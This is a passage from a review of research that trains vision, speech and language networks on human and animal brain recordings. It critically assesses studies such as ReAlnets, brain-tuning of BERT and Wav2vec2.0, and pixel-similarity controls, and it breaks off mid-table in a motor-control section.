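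The statistical tests compare ten networks with CORnet, so they show that the gain is consistent across the people who supplied the EEG. They are much weaker evidence that the gain would hold for other people or other pictures, because the fMRI data cover only three people and 50 photographs.

Lu and colleagues trained four more sets of networks to find out what the improvement depended on. The table shows how their similarity to the brain differed from CORnet's.

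| Training | Similarity to EEG | Similarity to fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | higher | higher |
| Without the contrastive term | higher, by about as much | higher, but by less |
| Without the squared error | no significant change | lower |
| EEG from a different photograph | no significant change | lower |
| EEG scrambled in time | no significant change | lower |

The networks trained on mismatched EEG were given the same photographs as the ReAlnets, so the photographs alone do not explain the gain. This is clearer evidence that the content of the recordings matters than some of the V1 studies provided, because shuffled or random data worked about as well in those studies. But the gain is in similarity to the brain, which is close to what the training rewarded, and a network can improve on this measure without becoming more useful or behaving more like a person.

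The researchers also looked for features that the ReAlnets represented more strongly than CORnet did. They compared the RDM of each network's last visual layer with RDMs for 49 properties of objects, such as whether something is food. Food-related, artificial and electronic properties showed the largest increases. The training photographs may contain more food than ImageNet does, so the researchers removed all the food pictures and retrained the networks. The food-related increase shrank but did not disappear. The networks trained on scrambled EEG also represented some of these properties more strongly, so part of the change does not depend on what the EEG recorded about each picture.

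### Effects on behaviour

The evidence that EEG training makes a network behave more like people is weaker. Lu and colleagues used two Brain-Score tests of whether a network and people get the same images wrong. The ReAlnets' average score was significantly higher than CORnet's (*p* = 0.022), mainly because of their results on the test that uses colour photographs unlike those in ordinary training sets.

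However, they tried four values of β, and only the networks trained with β = 100 behaved significantly more like humans. Correcting for the four attempts would raise the *p* value to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The networks trained with β = 1,000 matched EEG and fMRI even better, but their behaviour did not improve significantly.

Two variations also gave mixed results. ReAlnets based on ResNet18 instead of CORnet-S became more similar to EEG and fMRI recordings. Their average improvement in behaviour was not significant (*p* = 0.13), although they did improve on the test with colour photographs. A single network trained on the EEG of all ten people matched brain recordings better than CORnet did but scored slightly worse on behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest that pooling people's data loses individual detail that behaviour depends on. The lower score could also mean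 that the small gain in behaviour was partly due to chance.

The ReAlnets classified 69.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, somewhat fewer than CORnet. A network trained on the same new photographs without any EEG lost about as much accuracy, so the brain data probably did not cause the loss. The new photographs had no ImageNet labels, so the researchers had to use CORnet's own answers as labels.

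### The same method with fMRI

Lu and Wang (2025), in *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, used much the same method as the EEG study, but with fMRI recordings. They reduced recordings from the whole visual cortex to 1,024 numbers per photograph, three times as many as in the EEG study. But their data covered only three people and 1,200 photographs.

Lu and Wang report that training on fMRI improved the match with fMRI from the same three people, with fMRI from five others, and with the EEG recordings used for the first ReAlnets. Earlier, training on EEG had improved the match with fMRI. Together, the studies suggest that a network can learn something about human vision that both kinds of recording contain.

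With β above 10, the fMRI-trained networks' behavioural scores on the same two Brain-Score tests were not significantly different from CORnet's, but they were higher than those of a control network trained on the same photographs without fMRI. One explanation is that retraining with CORnet's own answers as labels made behaviour less human-like, and the fMRI data made up for the loss. If so, the recordings helped, but keeping the original CORnet would have worked as well.

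### Guidance from successive visual areas

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked whether it matters which brain area a network learns from. They expected a network to gain more robustness from a late area of the ventral stream than from an early one, because later areas are more tolerant of changes in an object's appearance.

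Their main results come from one person, who had viewed 9,841 photographs in a powerful scanner. For each of seven brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and four later ones), the researchers trained a network to predict that area's responses and used the predictions as the teacher, as in the mouse and monkey V1 studies.

The student network was a ResNet18 that learned to classify photographs into 50 ImageNet categories. Its two outputs, the category and the predicted brain response, were both computed from the last layer before them. So even the network trained to predict V1 responses had to keep information about them up to that layer, although matching late layers to V1 had done harm in Federer and colleagues' study.

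They attacked the networks with adversarial perturbations of increasing size and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean photographs. All seven brain-guided networks did better than the four controls. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least and about equally, guidance from V4 helped more, and guidance from the later areas helped most. The order was similar with four other kinds of attack, and when the networks' features were used to write captions instead of to name objects. The order also held on the small photographs in CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller.

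The controls included a network trained without brain guidance and one trained on the outputs of a predictor with random connections. Two others were trained on predicted responses from V1 or from the most helpful late area, but the responses were paired with the wrong photographs. None of these networks became comparably robust, so an extra task or a target with brain-like statistics was not enough to produce the improvement.

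#### Comparison with ordinary smoothing

Networks guided by recordings from later brain areas also responded more smoothly: small changes to a photograph changed their classification error less. Smoothness usually makes a network harder to fool, and ordinary training methods can increase it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained five more networks with different amounts of weight decay, which discourages large connection strengths. They chose the amounts to give these networks a range of smoothness similar to that of the brain-guided ones.

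The two groups differed in how they classified pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. People mostly go by shape, while ordinary networks often go by texture. Brain guidance moved the networks towards shape, especially when the recordings came from a late area. Weight decay had a weaker effect.

The brain-guided networks were also harder to fool with perturbations designed for the unguided network, even compared with weight-decay networks of equal smoothness. RSA suggests a reason. The weight-decay networks had nearly the same geometry as the unguided network, so they probably shared its weaknesses, whereas the brain-guided networks had a different geometry. The comparison at equal smoothness did not test perturbations designed for the brain-guided networks themselves, which an attacker with access to those networks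 could create.

Weight decay is also a mild form of smoothing. The experiment shows that brain guidance does something different from weight decay, but leaves open how it compares with adversarial training or other methods designed to make networks robust.

#### What the order of the areas means

The ranking of the areas fits the theory that the ventral stream builds robustness in stages. Shao and colleagues found a similar order in three other people, so the ranking does not depend entirely on one brain.

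Signal quality may partly explain why recordings from some areas helped more than others. The most helpful area, called TO, also had the highest noise ceiling, and the predictor trained on it was the most accurate. Cleaner recordings could help more regardless of where in the visual system they come from. TO is also an awkward end point for the theory, because researchers know it mainly for responding to motion, although it may contribute to perceiving three-dimensional shape. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether shape processing or the better signal accounts for TO's advantage. One test would be to add noise to the recordings from the later areas until all seven predictors were equally accurate, then retrain the networks.

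## Human recordings as a teacher for speech and language models

Stories are well suited to fMRI because a person can lie still in a scanner and follow them for hours. Several groups have further trained existing speech or language models to predict the recorded brain activity of people listening or reading, a method called brain-tuning. Many of these researchers mainly want a better model of the brain. Some also report that the tuned models do better on language tasks, though this is harder to establish.

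### How brain-tuning works

While someone listens to a story, an fMRI scanner images their brain about every two seconds. Researchers give the same audio to a speech model, which converts it into a sequence of activity patterns (one for every 20 milliseconds of sound in some popular models). They average these patterns over a stretch of audio, and a readout predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the averages. Gradient descent then adjusts both the readout and the model to reduce the prediction error. The procedure for a text model is much the same, but uses words instead of sound.

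The blood's response peaks five to eight seconds after the neurons fire, so each image mostly reflects words the person heard several seconds earlier. Researchers therefore predict each image from the preceding audio, for example the last ten seconds. After training, they discard the readout and keep the model.

Some researchers let training change all the layers that process the activity patterns. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix *W* with 768 rows and 768 columns, the corrected matrix is

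*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* has 768 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 768 columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*. When *r* is 4, they have 6,144 entries between them, about 1% of the 589,824 in *W*. With so few adjustable numbers, the model has less room to fit noise in the recordings or to lose what it already knew.

Brain-tuning rewards linear predictivity, which many of these studies call "brain alignment", rather than a match between RDMs. Li and colleagues' objection to fitted weights therefore applies here too. A model can learn to predict the recordings better without its geometry becoming more like the brain's.

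### Tuning BERT on a novel

Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, used brain recordings to tune BERT, a text model that had learned language mainly by filling in missing words in books and Wikipedia. They had fMRI recordings from nine people and MEG recordings from eight, all reading the same chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The chapter had 5,176 words, shown one every half-second, so reading it took about 43 minutes.

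For each fMRI image, BERT received the 20 words that had appeared in the preceding ten seconds. The researchers trained on three quarters of the chapter and tested on the rest. They checked whether BERT's predictions for 20 images were closer to those images than to 20 others, which would happen half the time by chance.

The tuned model predicted brain activity better than the original BERT, particularly in areas that process language. The improvement also carried over to other people. The researchers tuned BERT on the person whose brain activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only a new readout for each of the others. The frozen model still predicted their activity better than the original did. Tuning on MEG before fMRI helped slightly for some people and not at all for others.

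They then tested two of the tuned models on GLUE, a standard set of English language tasks. The model tuned on MEG and then fMRI scored 65.4 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 61.0 for the original BERT, and 91.7 on a question-answering task, compared with 89.0. It scored slightly lower on judging whether sentences have similar meanings (89.3 against 89.7). The researchers took the original BERT's scores from published results instead of running the tests themselves. Schwartz and colleagues conclude only that tuning did no harm, and these differences don't support a stronger claim.

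Further exposure to the chapter could explain some of the improvement in predicting brain activity. The comparison model was a frozen BERT, which could not adapt to the novel's style and characters. A copy of BERT trained to fill in missing words in the same chapter would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not train one.

### Speech models and the meaning of words

Speech models seemed to have more to gain from brain-tuning than text models. Earlier work had found that speech models predict activity in the brain's language regions mostly from low-level features of speech, such as which sounds occur, and that their representations group words by sound more than by meaning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) tested whether brain recordings could correct this.

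The researchers tuned Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, which processes audio before a decoder turns it into text. Each of the three has about 90 million connection weights. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had learned from about 960 hours of audio by predicting missing stretches, and Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. The brain recordings came from eight people who had each listened to 27 autobiographical stories, 6.4 hours in all. The researchers tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, using 24 stories for training and one for the final test.

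Tuning raised the linear predictivity of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT in language regions by about 30%. It made no significant difference for Whisper in those regions, or for any of the models in the primary auditory regions.

To check what the predictions relied on, the researchers removed from each model's activations whatever they could predict from a low-level feature, then measured linear predictivity again. The impact of the feature is

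*R* = 100 × (*B*ₒ − *B*ᵣ) / *B*ₒ

where *B*ₒ is the original score and *B*ᵣ the score after the removal. If removing a feature lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.21, its impact is 30%. Tuning reduced the average impact in language regions for all three models, including Whisper. This is good evidence that the models came to predict these regions from something other than the sound of speech, although it doesn't establish that the something is meaning.

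#### Performance on speech tasks

The tuned models also did better on five of six speech tasks. The exception was emotion recognition, which depends heavily on tone of voice. The researchers used the same stories to compare recordings with several other training targets. The last three rows of the table cover only Wav2vec2.0.

| Target used for further training | Performance compared with the untuned model |
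|---|---|
| fMRI responses to the same audio | better on five of six tasks |
| fMRI responses to other parts of the stories | generally worse |
| Activity of a larger speech model (800 million weights) | about equal or better |
| Missing stretches of the story audio, as in the original training | about equal |
| Activity of the text model GPT-2 Medium | better on two tasks |
| Activity of the text model Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | better on the same two tasks |

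The fourth row shows the effect of exposure to the stories alone. Another 200 passes through the audio, without brain data, barely improved Wav2vec2.0. This is plausible, because the 6.4 hours of stories are less than 0.7% of the audio the model had already been trained on. The researchers did not report the same test for HuBERT or Whisper.

The last row is less favourable to the recordings, because Llama 2 improved two tasks slightly more than fMRI did. These were the only two tasks that improved with the text models, and also the two that improved most with fMRI. The recordings did, however, help with more of the tasks.

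It is also doubtful that the two tasks measure understanding. In one, the model identifies which of 39 speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it sorts sentences by why the designers of a speech collection included them: to bring out dialect, to cover many sounds in few words, or to add variety. Moussa and colleagues treat these as the tasks that benefit most from semantics because training on text models helps with them. But a text model's activity also indicates which words are being spoken, and a model with that information can work out the sounds without understanding the sentence.

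In a better test of understanding, the model must match a spoken request to one of 46 actions, such as setting an alarm in response to "wake me up at eight o'clock". The brain-tuned models also improved on this test. However, earlier work had found that speech models can do such tasks by relying on sounds, and training on text models did not clearly help.

On every task except speech recognition, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer and averaged the results across layers. This makes the practical benefit hard to judge, because an engineer would use the best layer, and brain-tuning could raise the average by improving weak layers while leaving the best one unchanged. Whisper's gains are also hard to judge, because its untuned encoder often did little better than guessing on these tests, and the researchers had removed the decoder it normally works with.

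They also measured distances between the models' representations of about 2,000 words, each paired with words of similar sound and words of similar meaning. After tuning, the late layers of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT were less biased towards sound over meaning. This is more direct evidence of a change in what the representations emphasise, because the measurement doesn't depend on a classifier trained for a particular task.

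### BrainWavLM and a text model as the rival teacher

In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to tune another speech model, WavLM, with 18 to 20 hours of fMRI from each of three people in the same collection of recordings. They froze the 68 million weights in the part of WavLM they used. LoRA added only 166,000 adjustable weights, while the readout had at least 8.5 million.

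Their training loss was

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ corr(*R*ₜ, *R̂*ₜ)

where *R*ₜ is the fMRI image at time *t*, *R̂*ₜ is the predicted image, *T* is the number of images, and the correlation is across voxels. Because it compares the spatial pattern within each image, the loss differs from the final score, which measures how well the predictions follow each voxel over time. Vattikonda and colleagues chose it because it made training faster. Since the loss could not show when the score had stopped improving, they fitted a new readout after each pass through the data, scored the model on two stories kept for this purpose, and used the version that did best.

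Brain-tuning improved WavLM's average score for predicting brain data by 12.5%. When the researchers instead trained WavLM to reproduce the activity of the text model LLaMA (33 billion weights), the score rose by 11.1%. They interpret the difference as a sign that the recordings contain relevant information that LLaMA lacks, but with three participants, the evidence is weak. It is more striking that a training target containing no brain data gave almost 90% of the improvement.

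Whole-brain tuning had worsened predictions in early auditory cortex, perhaps because auditory cortex supplies fewer than 3,000 of the more than 80,000 voxels and so has little influence on the loss. The researchers also tried tuning on auditory cortex alone. Averaged over all of auditory cortex, this improved predictions by 5.5%, compared with 4% for whole-brain tuning. In the rest of the brain, it improved them by 11%, compared with 13% for whole-brain tuning.

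Recordings from a small region concerned mainly with sound therefore provided most of the benefit for regions concerned with language. Vattikonda and colleagues conclude that the features learned from auditory cortex generalise. However, training on almost any signal that depends on the speech might produce much of the same gain. Tuning on one hemisphere also helped with the other by a similar amount, which fits both explanations.

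After whole-brain tuning, simple classifiers and predictors were better at recovering word meanings from the model's late layers, as measured by a standard table of word vectors, and worse at recovering acoustic detail. By the output layer, word meanings were about as easy to recover as after training on LLaMA. The researchers did not test the model on practical tasks. They also had no version of WavLM trained further on the stories alone, so their results don't rule out an effect of exposure to the stories.

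### Learning from several listeners

Tuning one model per person limits how much data each model can use. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) combined recordings from several people. They first projected each person's recordings onto a standard map of the cortex, so that a given position in the data corresponded to roughly the same place in every brain. A single readout could then predict all the participants' responses.

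They used LoRA to tune Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT on the three people with the most data, who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. For each batch of audio, they updated the model on one person's responses, then the next person's. This worked better than averaging the responses first, perhaps because averaging discards individual differences that carry information. They kept five other people's data for testing, along with a story not used in training.

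The tuned models reached the untuned models' best score for a new person with about a fifth of that person's recordings, or roughly 1.3 hours for someone who had listened for 6.4 hours. Models tuned on one person needed about twice as much. With all the recordings, the tuned models scored up to 50% higher than the untuned models' best.

The fivefold saving applies to the data needed to fit a readout for a new person. Tuning the model still required about 48 hours of recordings, but the researchers only have to do this once, and other laboratories can use the tuned model.

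A harder test used 16 people from a separate experiment, with different scanner timing and a new 56-minute story. The model tuned on three people improved predictions for this group too, and did nearly as well as one tuned on the group itself. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only about particular listeners or stories.

Exposure to the stories doesn't explain the better predictions either. Moussa and Toneva trained Wav2vec2.0 on the same audio with its original task, and its linear predictivity did not improve. Training it on Llama 2's activity did help, but the gain levelled off below that of brain-tuning. The recordings therefore provided something useful for predicting brain activity that the text model did not.

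On speech tasks, the recordings had no such advantage. The researchers tested the models on only two such tasks, identifying speech sounds and sorting sentences by type, although they describe the results as better performance on semantic tasks. The brain-tuned models improved as they received more recordings and eventually matched the models trained on Llama 2. Producing training targets with a text model costs far less than scanning three people for 16 hours each. Once the recordings exist, however, brain-tuning is faster, taking about 6 hours on two graphics processors compared with about 10 for training on Llama 2.

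### Better models of the brain

Better predictions are valuable to neuroscience in themselves, even though matching a text model on speech tasks would be a disappointing result if the only aim were to improve speech technology. Toneva and others want to use language models as "model organisms", systems that they can examine and alter in ways that are impossible with a person. A speech model that predicts language regions mostly from sounds is a poor stand-in for those regions, so tuning that makes it rely less on sounds is useful progress.

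Researchers can also use a tuned model to study people who can spend only an hour or so in a scanner, and to investigate which features different parts of the brain share, as Vattikonda and colleagues did with the two hemispheres. Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models*, likewise present brain-tuning as a way to improve models of the brain.

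Better prediction of brain recordings still does not show that a model processes language as people do. Feghhi and colleagues showed that simple properties of the material can account for much of a text model's brain score. A brain-tuned model also can't be used to argue that models and brains independently learn similar representations, because its resemblance to the brain comes partly from training on brain recordings.

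### Text models after BERT

Merlin and Toneva (2026) asked in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* whether making a text model less brain-like would damage its grasp of language. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. The brain recordings came from the Harry Potter experiment and from six people who read 11 stories.

They trained three versions of each model with LoRA. All the versions continued training on their original language task with the text that the participants had read, so any effect of exposure to it should have been similar across the three.

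- In the misaligned version, a readout learned to predict the recordings, but the researchers reversed the sign of the correction before passing it back to the model. The model therefore changed in ways that made the readout fail.
- The control version used the same reversal with the fMRI images in scrambled order.
- The brain-tuned version learned to predict the recordings in the ordinary way.

The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and the organisation of longer texts. A model won on a dataset if it scored significantly higher than its rival, so the results measure how often one model was better but not by how much.

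Overall, the misaligned models won less often than the controls. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it just missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic ability.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that the brain and the language tasks depend on some of the same information. To stop a readout from predicting brain activity, training may have to remove information about word meanings or grammar, which affect brain activity and are also needed for the tasks. The resulting drop in performance doesn't show that a model needs brain recordings to learn that information.

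The brain-tuned versions of all three models beat their controls with both sets of recordings. Exposure to the text can't explain this. But the control models were trained to make a readout fail and the brain-tuned ones to make it succeed, so the two differed in more than whether the recordings were in the right order. A model tuned in the ordinary way on scrambled recordings would have been a better control.

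The comparison with the untuned models matters more to anyone choosing a model. Brain-tuning helped in most combinations of model and recordings, but in some the untuned model was better. Part of brain-tuning's advantage over the controls may therefore have come from damage to the controls.

#### Recordings from bilingual readers

People who speak two languages appear to represent meaning similarly in both. Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether brain recordings from bilingual people could improve a model in several languages, in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*. They fine-tuned monolingual and multilingual text models, including English and Chinese versions of BERT, on fMRI recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese.

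About 70% of the voxels in regions that respond to meaning were easier to predict after tuning. The table shows the number of language tasks on which the tuned models beat the originals.

| Language of the recordings | Model | English tasks improved | Chinese tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the tasks | monolingual | 7 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| Same as the tasks | multilingual | 8 of 9 | 7 of 7 |
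| The other language | monolingual | 8 of 9 | 6 of 7 |
| The other language | multilingual | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 |

The pattern is consistent, but the counts don't show how large the improvements were. If each task's score were equally likely to rise or fall, a model would improve on at least 7 of 9 tasks about 9% of the time. This would be much less likely to happen in every row, but the rows aren't independent because they share tasks and models.

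Tuning on recordings in the other language helped at least as much as tuning on recordings in the same one. Negi and colleagues attribute this to meanings that the two languages share in the bilingual brain. In support, they report that models tuned on recordings from bilingual people did better on 6 of 7 tasks than models tuned on recordings from monolingual people. But further training could also have helped largely regardless of what the recordings contained. Comparing the tuned models with the originals can't separate these explanations or rule out an effect of exposure to the stories. Comparing the models tuned on bilingual and monolingual recordings is more informative, as long as the two sets of recordings are equally large and clean.

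### Whether the gains extend to larger models

None of these experiments tuned a model comparable to today's leading language models. BERT dates from 2018, most of the speech models have around 90 million weights, and the largest models that Toneva's group tuned have about 1 billion. The larger text models, such as the 33-billion-weight LLaMA in the BrainWavLM study, only supplied training targets.

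Limited evidence suggests that larger models gain less from brain-tuning, which makes it less promising for practical use. Moussa and colleagues tuned versions of HuBERT with 90 million, 317 million and 1 billion weights on the same recordings, and found that the gains on three speech tasks shrank as model size increased. In a separate comparison, the tuned 90-million-weight version came close to the untuned 317-million-weight version, both on the tasks and in predicting activity in language regions. Brain-tuning may therefore partly make up for small size, but an engineer could usually use the larger model instead.

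One explanation is that larger models have already learned from audio most of what they could learn from the recordings. Another is that they need more recordings. Moussa and colleagues found that Wav2vec2.0 gained less when tuned on less brain data, and in the later study with several listeners, the gains were still growing when all the data had been used. Tuning the largest HuBERT on all the listeners together would help show which explanation is right.

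## Whether the benefit comes from the brain data

When a network does better after training on brain recordings, the improvement may have little to do with the brain data. The training also gives the network a second target, constrains its activity and often exposes it to new pictures or stories, and any of these could help. To find out which of these helped, researchers train another copy of the network on a substitute target and compare the gains.

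### Rival explanations and their controls

| Possible source of the gain | Substitute target | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Any second target | Random numbers, or recordings paired with the wrong inputs | A wrong target can do harm, so beating it may prove little |
| Overall statistics of the recordings, such as how alike the patterns are on average | Scrambled recordings or random numbers with the same statistics | Researchers have to decide which statistics to keep |
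| Similarity between the inputs themselves | Similarities computed from pixels or sound | A poor measure of input similarity makes the recordings look better than they are |
| Behaviour that accompanies the brain activity | Recorded movements or people's judgements | Behaviour also comes from a brain, so a tie shows only that the recordings are unnecessary |

If a substitute improves a network as much as the recordings do, the recordings aren't needed for that gain. The two could still help for different reasons. One test is to train a network on both and see whether the gains add together. Another is to remove from the recordings everything the substitute predicts, then train on what remains.

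If the real recordings do better than the substitute, interpreting that result depends on how the substitute compares with having no second target. In the 2021 study of monkey V1, shuffled responses left robustness almost unchanged, so the real responses must have contributed something. When shuffled recordings make a network worse than an ordinary one, the real recordings could do better than the shuffled ones without improving the network.

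The weight given to a training target in the loss also matters, because a target that helps at one weight can hurt at ten times that weight. If researchers find the best weight for the recordings and then use it for every substitute, the comparison favours the recordings.

Training a network on brain recordings also exposes it to new material, which could itself improve the network. Further training on the same material without the recordings controls for this. In the speech studies, this control produced almost no gain, but training on a text model's activity instead of the recordings produced much of the gain seen with the recordings.

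### The statistics of the recordings

*Improved object recognition using neural networks* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the V1 experiment with CORnet-Z that Jain and colleagues cite as evidence against the recordings. The recordings came from 392 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques shown 270 photographs. The network had to match a table of cosine similarities between the V1 patterns for every pair of photographs, but only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the CIFAR-100 training set.

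Federer and colleagues tried three substitutes for the V1 responses. For one, they shuffled each neuron's responses across the photographs independently, which keeps the neuron's range of firing rates but destroys any information about the photographs. The other two were sets of random numbers, one with the mean and standard deviation of the V1 responses and one with a much higher mean.

The shuffled recordings improved accuracy nearly as much as the real ones. Random numbers with V1's mean and standard deviation helped less, so random data matched the real recordings less closely than Jain and colleagues' account suggests. The types of error show a similar pattern. CIFAR-100's categories form 20 larger groups, such as small mammals, and mistaking a mouse for a hamster is less serious than mistaking it for a skyscraper. The share of errors that stayed within the right group was 22.8% without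 a second target, 23.9% with either the real or the shuffled recordings, 23.7% with the V1-like random numbers, and 22.6% with the high-mean random numbers.

A short calculation suggests why the high mean didn't help. For independent random patterns with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the typical cosine similarity is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

With the V1 values, μ = 0.495 and σ = 0.582, this is 0.42. With a mean of 5, it is 0.99, so the network would have to give every photograph almost the same pattern. Such a target is bad for any network that has to tell photographs apart, so we can learn little about V1 from its failure. The V1-like targets allow the patterns to differ much more, and Federer and colleagues found that V1 training made the activity of first-layer units more varied. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because it kept rising at higher weights while accuracy fell.

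Federer and colleagues first gave every target the weight that had worked best for the real recordings, then reached similar conclusions with two other weights. Training deeper layers on recordings from V4 and IT lowered accuracy, but they caution that they may not have found the right weight or length of training for those areas.

### Pixel similarities instead of mouse V1

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether the 2019 mouse study needed neural recordings. Photographs with similar pixel values may evoke similar activity in V1. To measure pixel similarity, the researchers turned each photograph into a list of pixel values, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity between the lists. The results had a correlation of 0.83 with the V1-based similarities used in the mouse study, so they account for about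 69% of the variance in those similarities.

Attias and colleagues then trained ResNet18 with the same loss as the mouse study but with pixel similarities as the target. This gave some protection against random noise and against the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large disturbance to a picture and shrinks it while the network still makes the error. It gave no protection against perturbations calculated to fool an ordinary network and then applied to this one.

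A cruder version of the target worked better:

*S*ᵢⱼ = 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
*S*ᵢⱼ = −1 if it is below −0.8
*S*ᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise

(Arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1, so in practice they used values just short of these.) Training on this target makes the network give nearly the same pattern to very similar photographs and unrelated patterns to most other pairs.

This could protect against noise. Suppose noise adds 10% to the variance of a photograph's pixels. The similarity between the clean and noisy versions is then 1/√1.1, or about 0.95. It stays above 0.8 until the noise has more than half the variance of the photograph. A network that has learned to treat photographs with similarities above 0.8 as the same will probably treat many noisy copies like the originals.

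The network trained on this target matched the mouse-trained network on random noise, transferred perturbations and the Boundary Attack. Neither network resisted the SimBA attack better than an ordinary one. SimBA changes a picture in small steps and keeps each step that makes the network less confident of the right answer. Attias and colleagues also found that their network relied more on the coarse structure of pictures and gained most on distortions that affect fine detail, and they cite earlier work that found a similar reliance in mouse-trained networks. These shared strengths and weaknesses make it more likely that the two kinds of training work in the same way.

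The pixel method also requires far fewer resources. It needs no animals, it works with photographs from the classification task itself, and 100 photographs are enough for some benefit.

Neither method performs nearly as well as adversarial training. Attias and colleagues compared their network with three that they describe as adversarially trained, and theirs did worse on colour photographs with ordinary distortions such as blur. They did not make this comparison for the mouse-trained network, but the mouse study had already reported a wide gap between that network and adversarial training.

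#### What this shows for V1, and what it leaves open for IT

The robustness reported in the mouse study does not depend on brain recordings. The recordings may still have contained something that raw pixel similarities lack, since only the V1 target and the thresholded pixel target helped against transferred perturbations. That something may be just a wider spread of values, because the V1 similarities covered a larger range than the pixel similarities, and thresholding also exaggerates the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs. The researchers could also adjust the threshold but had no equivalent setting for the V1 target, so the tie between the two targets may slightly overstate how well the pixel method works. Training on the part of the V1 target that pixels do not predict would show whether the recordings added anything.

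The result may not hold for the study of monkey V1, where the network predicted the responses of individual neurons and was tested on other kinds of distortion. A comparable substitute for the neural data in that study would be the responses of simple artificial filters tuned to edges.

Pixel similarities are a poor control for recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, since simple image models failed to reproduce IT's clusters in 2008. Testing whether the gains from monkey IT in the 2023 study depend on the brain data therefore requires a control target that groups pictures by what they show. Such a target could come from category labels, verbal descriptions, a larger network's activity or people's similarity judgements.

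### Are IT neurons robust enough to copy?

The finding by Guo and colleagues that monkey neurons are about as easy to disrupt as the units of adversarially trained networks rests on recordings from 21 sites in one monkey's IT cortex. For site *i*, they defined sensitivity to perturbations of size ε as

*s*ᵢ(ε) = average over pictures *x* of max |*r*ᵢ(*x*) − *r*ᵢ(*x* + δ)|, for ‖δ‖ < ε

where *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the site's response and δ is the change to the picture. They divided this by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures, which allowed them to compare a site's spikes with the activations of a network's units.

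An attacker can calculate the most disruptive change to a picture for an artificial network from its connection strengths, but nobody knows these strengths for a monkey's brain. Guo and colleagues built a model of the sites from an adversarially trained network, calculated perturbations that should disrupt the model, and showed the altered pictures to the monkey. They then refitted the model to the monkey's responses and repeated the process over six days. The effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth.

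The final perturbations had about a tenth of the effect on IT sites that similar perturbations had on units in an ordinary ResNet50, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly more stable than the IT sites. The attack on the monkey's neurons used an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used complete knowledge of them, so a better attack could only make the neurons look less stable.

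Even the sites' category preferences were fragile. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and searched for changes that would increase its response. On average, a perturbation of size 4.0 raised the response to the level of the site's favourite category. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1.73. At size 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories, and usually looked nothing like those categories.

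These results come from one animal. They weaken the case that using IT recordings makes a network more robust to adversarial attacks, but not the case that it makes the network's errors more like a person's.

### Motor cortex compared with recorded movement

When the recorded animal is moving, its movements are an obvious alternative to its neural activity as a training signal. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, compared the two for a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Both authors are affiliated with NeuroMentum AI, a company that may benefit from such a method.

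The cortical targets came from existing recordings of neurons in the primary motor cortex of three macaques as they reached. For each monkey, Kapitonova and Ball averaged the activity over repeated reaches of the same kind, which gave 36 conditions. They then kept only the four dimensions of activity most closely related to the hand's position and speed, so movement data helped to build the cortical target as well as the target it was compared with.

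They trained two kinds of controller. One was a GRU, a recurrent network that received feedback about the arm every 10 milliseconds. The other was a Transformer that produced all 40 sets of muscle commands at once, without feedback. Both minimised

*L* = *L*_reach − α ρ̄

where *L*_reach measures how far the hand ends up from the target, ρ̄ is an average of canonical correlations between the controller's activity and the cortical activity, and α is the strength of the cortical training (which they phased in over the first 60 updates). Canonical correlation allows stretching, so the controller did not have to reproduce the distances between cortical patterns.

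Kapitonova and Ball's unusually thorough controls included recorded movement, no second target, cortical activity assigned to the wrong reaches, smooth random signals with the same variances as the cortical activity, artificial spikes, and a simple hand-made code for the direction of the reach. They tried 40 strengths for each target, with 100 random starting points for each strength, so no target was disadvantaged by a strength chosen for another. The table gives the median squared error in mm² on the reaches used for training.

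| Controller | Monkey | No second target | Cortex | Recorded movement | Shuffled cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
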